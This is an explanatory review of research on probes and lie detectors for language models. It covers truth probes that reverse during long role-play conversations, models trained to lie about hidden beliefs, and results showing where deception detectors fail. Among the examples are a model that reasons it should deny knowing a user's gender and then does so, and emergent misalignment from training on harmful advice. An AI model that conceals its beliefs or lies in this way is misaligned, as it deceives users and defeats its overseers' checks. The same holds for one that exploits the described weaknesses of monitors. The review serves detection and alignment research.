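They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google. For each yes-or-no question they gave the model both possible answers in turn and recorded its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe to recognise the factual answer and summarised its performance as a margin:

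margin = Σ [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability, and the sum runs over all the questions. In a made-up example, a right answer that scores 4 and a wrong one that scores −3 add 7 to the margin. If the scores change to −2 and 1, the question adds −3. A negative total means the probe scores the wrong answers as more factual overall.

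Lampinen's team first tested a short prompt in which a user tells the model that it is opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples. With an empty prompt, the model answered 99% of general factual questions correctly, and the probe cleanly separated right from wrong answers. With the opposite-day prompt, the model answered only 11.8% correctly, and the margin between the probe's scores for right and wrong answers became negative. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

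The simplest explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than which one was true. The team therefore retrained it with opposite-day examples labelled by their actual truth, so that it had to work whether or not the model was following the rule. All the later experiments used the retrained probe.

They then replayed two longer conversations to the model as if it had taken part. One was a published conversation about whether an AI is conscious. In the other, the AI begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. After each turn they tested general questions and questions on the conversation's own topic. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma's answers:

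| Questions | Empty prompt | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99% | 95% |
| General facts, chakras conversation | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

As the answers changed, the probe's margin for the conversation's own topic became negative in both cases, while its margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. The chakras result is the more convincing one, because nobody can check whether "no" is the factual answer when a model is asked if it has conscious experiences.

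The result was much the same when the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so the reversal didn't depend on who had written the conversation. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The team could reproduce only the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, because that model answered the consciousness questions no better than chance to begin with.

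In another replay, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. Stories had a much weaker effect. The margin barely moved after the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious, but still far less than in the conversations.

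Steering was unreliable too. The team found a direction that pushed Gemma towards "yes" when the prompt was empty. After the chakras conversation, steering with the same direction pushed its answers to questions about chakras towards "no". After the consciousness conversation, steering worked about as expected, so a method that passes a check in one long conversation may still fail in another.

### Role-play or changed belief

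Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the model's representations adjust to whatever role it is playing. The rival view is that the conversation persuades the model and changes its own beliefs about chakras.

The argument between the two copies is the best evidence for role-play, because we would expect a role, but not a belief, to reverse with every change of speaker. The pattern also resembles Claude's representations of the present speaker's emotions. The weak effect of stories also supports role-play, because a story can contain the same claims without requiring the model to assert them in its own voice. The replays are weaker evidence than Lampinen and colleagues suggest. They take the similar results for replayed and real conversations as a sign of role-play, but a model has no memory of writing its earlier turns, so persuasion would also produce similar results in both.

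The rival view has some support. After the chakras conversation, the model answered no questions on the subject correctly. When the team added a turn in which the user asked for a critical review and the model admitted its errors, the margin recovered only partly and stayed below zero. If the model had only been playing a role, the margin should have recovered completely once it dropped the role.

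The experiments are inconclusive. They used only a few conversations, because each needed its own questions. The team read the activations after the answer was in the text, so the results don't show that these representations cause the answers. Asking a factual question might also change the role the model is playing. Nobody has yet traced the mechanism behind the reversal.

One way to tell whether a model believes a claim or is only playing a role is to check whether it stands by the claim and reasons from it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did this with models playing ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. They compared false claims the person would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false claims on the same topics the person would have rejected. They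 rescaled their truth probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

Giving Llama 3.3 70B a prompt or examples in context changed what it said but had little effect on the probe's readings. Three kinds of further training had different effects:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
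| A longer process that instils a character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row shows emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly in general. This row covers different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, so its figures are only roughly comparable with those in the other rows.

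The model in the first row could speak fluently as Darwin and still withdraw a claim when told that many experts disagreed, often without leaving the role, so it seems to be playing a part. The models in the other two rows seem closer to believing what they say. A probe that follows the model's own belief would miss many of their falsehoods, because their beliefs have shifted towards those falsehoods.

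These results seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. The difference may arise because the model in Lampinen's conversations had already made claims about the topic of the questions. This seems likelier than the explanation that Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn, where the character isn't speaking, because their results barely changed when they moved the statements to the assistant's turn. Testing whether Gemma would defend its claims about chakras and reason from them would show which group it belongs to.

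### How well lie detectors work

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They trained it on paired instructions to be honest or deceptive, rather than on true and false statements. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers when set to flag only 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set this threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

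*Liars' Bench*, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues also released in 2025, tested detectors on a wider range of lies, some produced by prompting and others by training. Cooney and colleagues report that both the deception probe and an older method based on follow-up questions did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

A lie detector's low score on a model trained to lie is hard to interpret, because the model may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Checking for hidden beliefs is also circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is a kind of lie detection.

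They therefore trained 13 new lying models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, and kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One model has a fixed belief that its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form *allée*. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the gender and should deny this, and then does so.

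The team compared four detectors. One was a version of the 2025 deception probe. A new probe called Did-You-Lie reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". A third method asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the statement and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50:

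| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from a badly placed threshold. The deception probe's AUROC on the trained liars was still 0.75, so it tended to score lies above honest responses. Across 31 models, all four detectors were better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models, but nobody has shown that this trend holds for trained liars.

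The fourth detector, another language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. That score overstates how well it detects lies, because the team had selected answers whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. A model can also settle on an answer before its written reasoning shows it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could often read a model's final answer to easy questions from its activations long before the answer was evident in the text. A judge that sees only the text would miss this gap, though the gap is not a lie, since the model hasn't stated anything it takes to be false.

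Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other checks.

### Failures from reading the wrong belief

Some of these failures might come from reading a character's belief instead of the assistant's. In the best test of this, von Klinski's team had three models play 15 characters who are wrong about the world, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 answers.

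Most earlier probes distinguished the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones fairly well. But the two kinds of answer came with different system prompts, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that the model was playing a character. The team therefore had the same character give both true and false answers under the same prompt. The flat-earther said either that the Earth is flat or that it is round.

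If a probe fails this harder test, it may be following the character's belief, but there are other possibilities. A truthful flat-earther is also disobeying the prompt and saying something improbable. The team separated these explanations with three further tests:

- *Likelihood.* A game rewards wrong answers until the model expects them, so the true answer becomes the unlikely one.
- *Character's belief.* The model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt does not tell it to say so.
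- *Obedience.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones.

The table gives the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that relied only on the property tested in a column would score near 0 in that column.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
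| Truth probe adapted to chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Deception probe (honest or dishonest instructions) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Deception probe (role-play scenarios) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five probes stayed above 0.5 in Nora's case, so reading the character's belief is evidently not the main problem, though the weaker scores suggest that her belief had some influence. The four earlier probes did far worse on obedience. They had learned to treat following instructions as telling the truth, probably because the two nearly always go together in their training data.

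That does not completely rule out the character's belief as a source of error. In Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers came from the same character, so something else must have caused the low score. One possible explanation is that playing a flat-earther brings in a whole outlook, while a single stipulated belief like Nora's does not. A committed flat-earther who says that the Earth is round should, in character, answer yes when then asked "did you lie?"

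The failures on trained liars seem to have another cause. When Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender in the prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. It did much worse when the model had learned the same secret through training, which suggests that the training changed the activations in a way that made the probe less accurate.

The new probe in the last row is an ordinary truth probe trained on additional examples, in which the prompt orders the model to answer "No" to everything and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe learns to score "Yes" as true even though that answer is improbable and disobeys the prompt. Its perfect scores on two of the special tests are unsurprising, since its training targeted those errors. Its success with the 15 characters, where its AUROC never fell below 0.90 in any of the three models, is more informative. It shows that a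 probe can still read what the assistant would say by default while the model plays a role.

Lampinen's team had also trained their probe on examples with inverted answers, and it still reversed. Both teams studied Gemma 3 27B. The obvious difference is that von Klinski's characters answered a single question, while Lampinen's conversations went on for many turns. Von Klinski and colleagues list long conversations as a gap in their work. Running the new probe on the chakras conversation would show whether the assistant's default belief persists there too. If it does, the reversal was a fault of the older probe; otherwise, a lie detector may have no separate belief to find once a role has gone on long enough.

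### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

Every lie detector relies on the assumption that a sincere statement normally expresses a belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out an odd consequence of this in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The first half presents the speaker as believing that it is raining, and the second half denies that belief. The sentence isn't odd if the speaker is only reading it aloud.

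Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used such sentences to test whether 12 models connect assertion with belief. They tested small and mid-sized Qwen, K2 and Gemma models, plus Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model judged whether it made sense for someone called Robin to say, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted such sentences more often than plain contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not make them more acceptable to the models.

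Changing what Robin was doing raised acceptance. In one version, a teacher asks her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. She reads that the side gate is closed and adds that she doesn't believe it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when models reasoned first and by 40 when they did not. In the same setting, acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. When Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", with the first half in her own words instead of the worksheet's, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models therefore distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it out.

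Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about the speaker. A listener who does so works backwards from what a speaker would say in each possible situation:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

Each model rated what Robin would say in 12 situations (the speaker task) and, separately, which situations she might be in after saying each sentence (the listener task). In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. Most models predicted that she would say it is not safe, following her belief rather than the evidence. They did not predict that she would say "It is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when given that sentence in the listener task, they rated this situation as plausible. Of the situations in which a model ruled out the sentence in the speaker task,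 it accepted between 2% and 34% in the listener task, depending on the model family. With reasoning, this rose to between 27% and 58%.

The team concludes that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The models' reasoning partly supports this, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. But the mismatch doesn't prove that the listeners are at fault. By the team's own account of the paradox, Robin can sensibly say the sentence about the skywalk, so the listeners were right to allow for it and the speakers were too strict. A listener may also reasonably expect others to follow looser rules than it does.

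The worksheet result is most directly relevant to lie detection, because a model that can distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud has part of what it needs to distinguish a lie from a quotation or a role. But its activations may not separate these cases in a form that a detector could use. An experimenter could test this by having a model state a falsehood in its own voice and then read the same falsehood from a worksheet. A truth probe should give both a low score because the sentence is false either way, while a lie detector should flag only the first.
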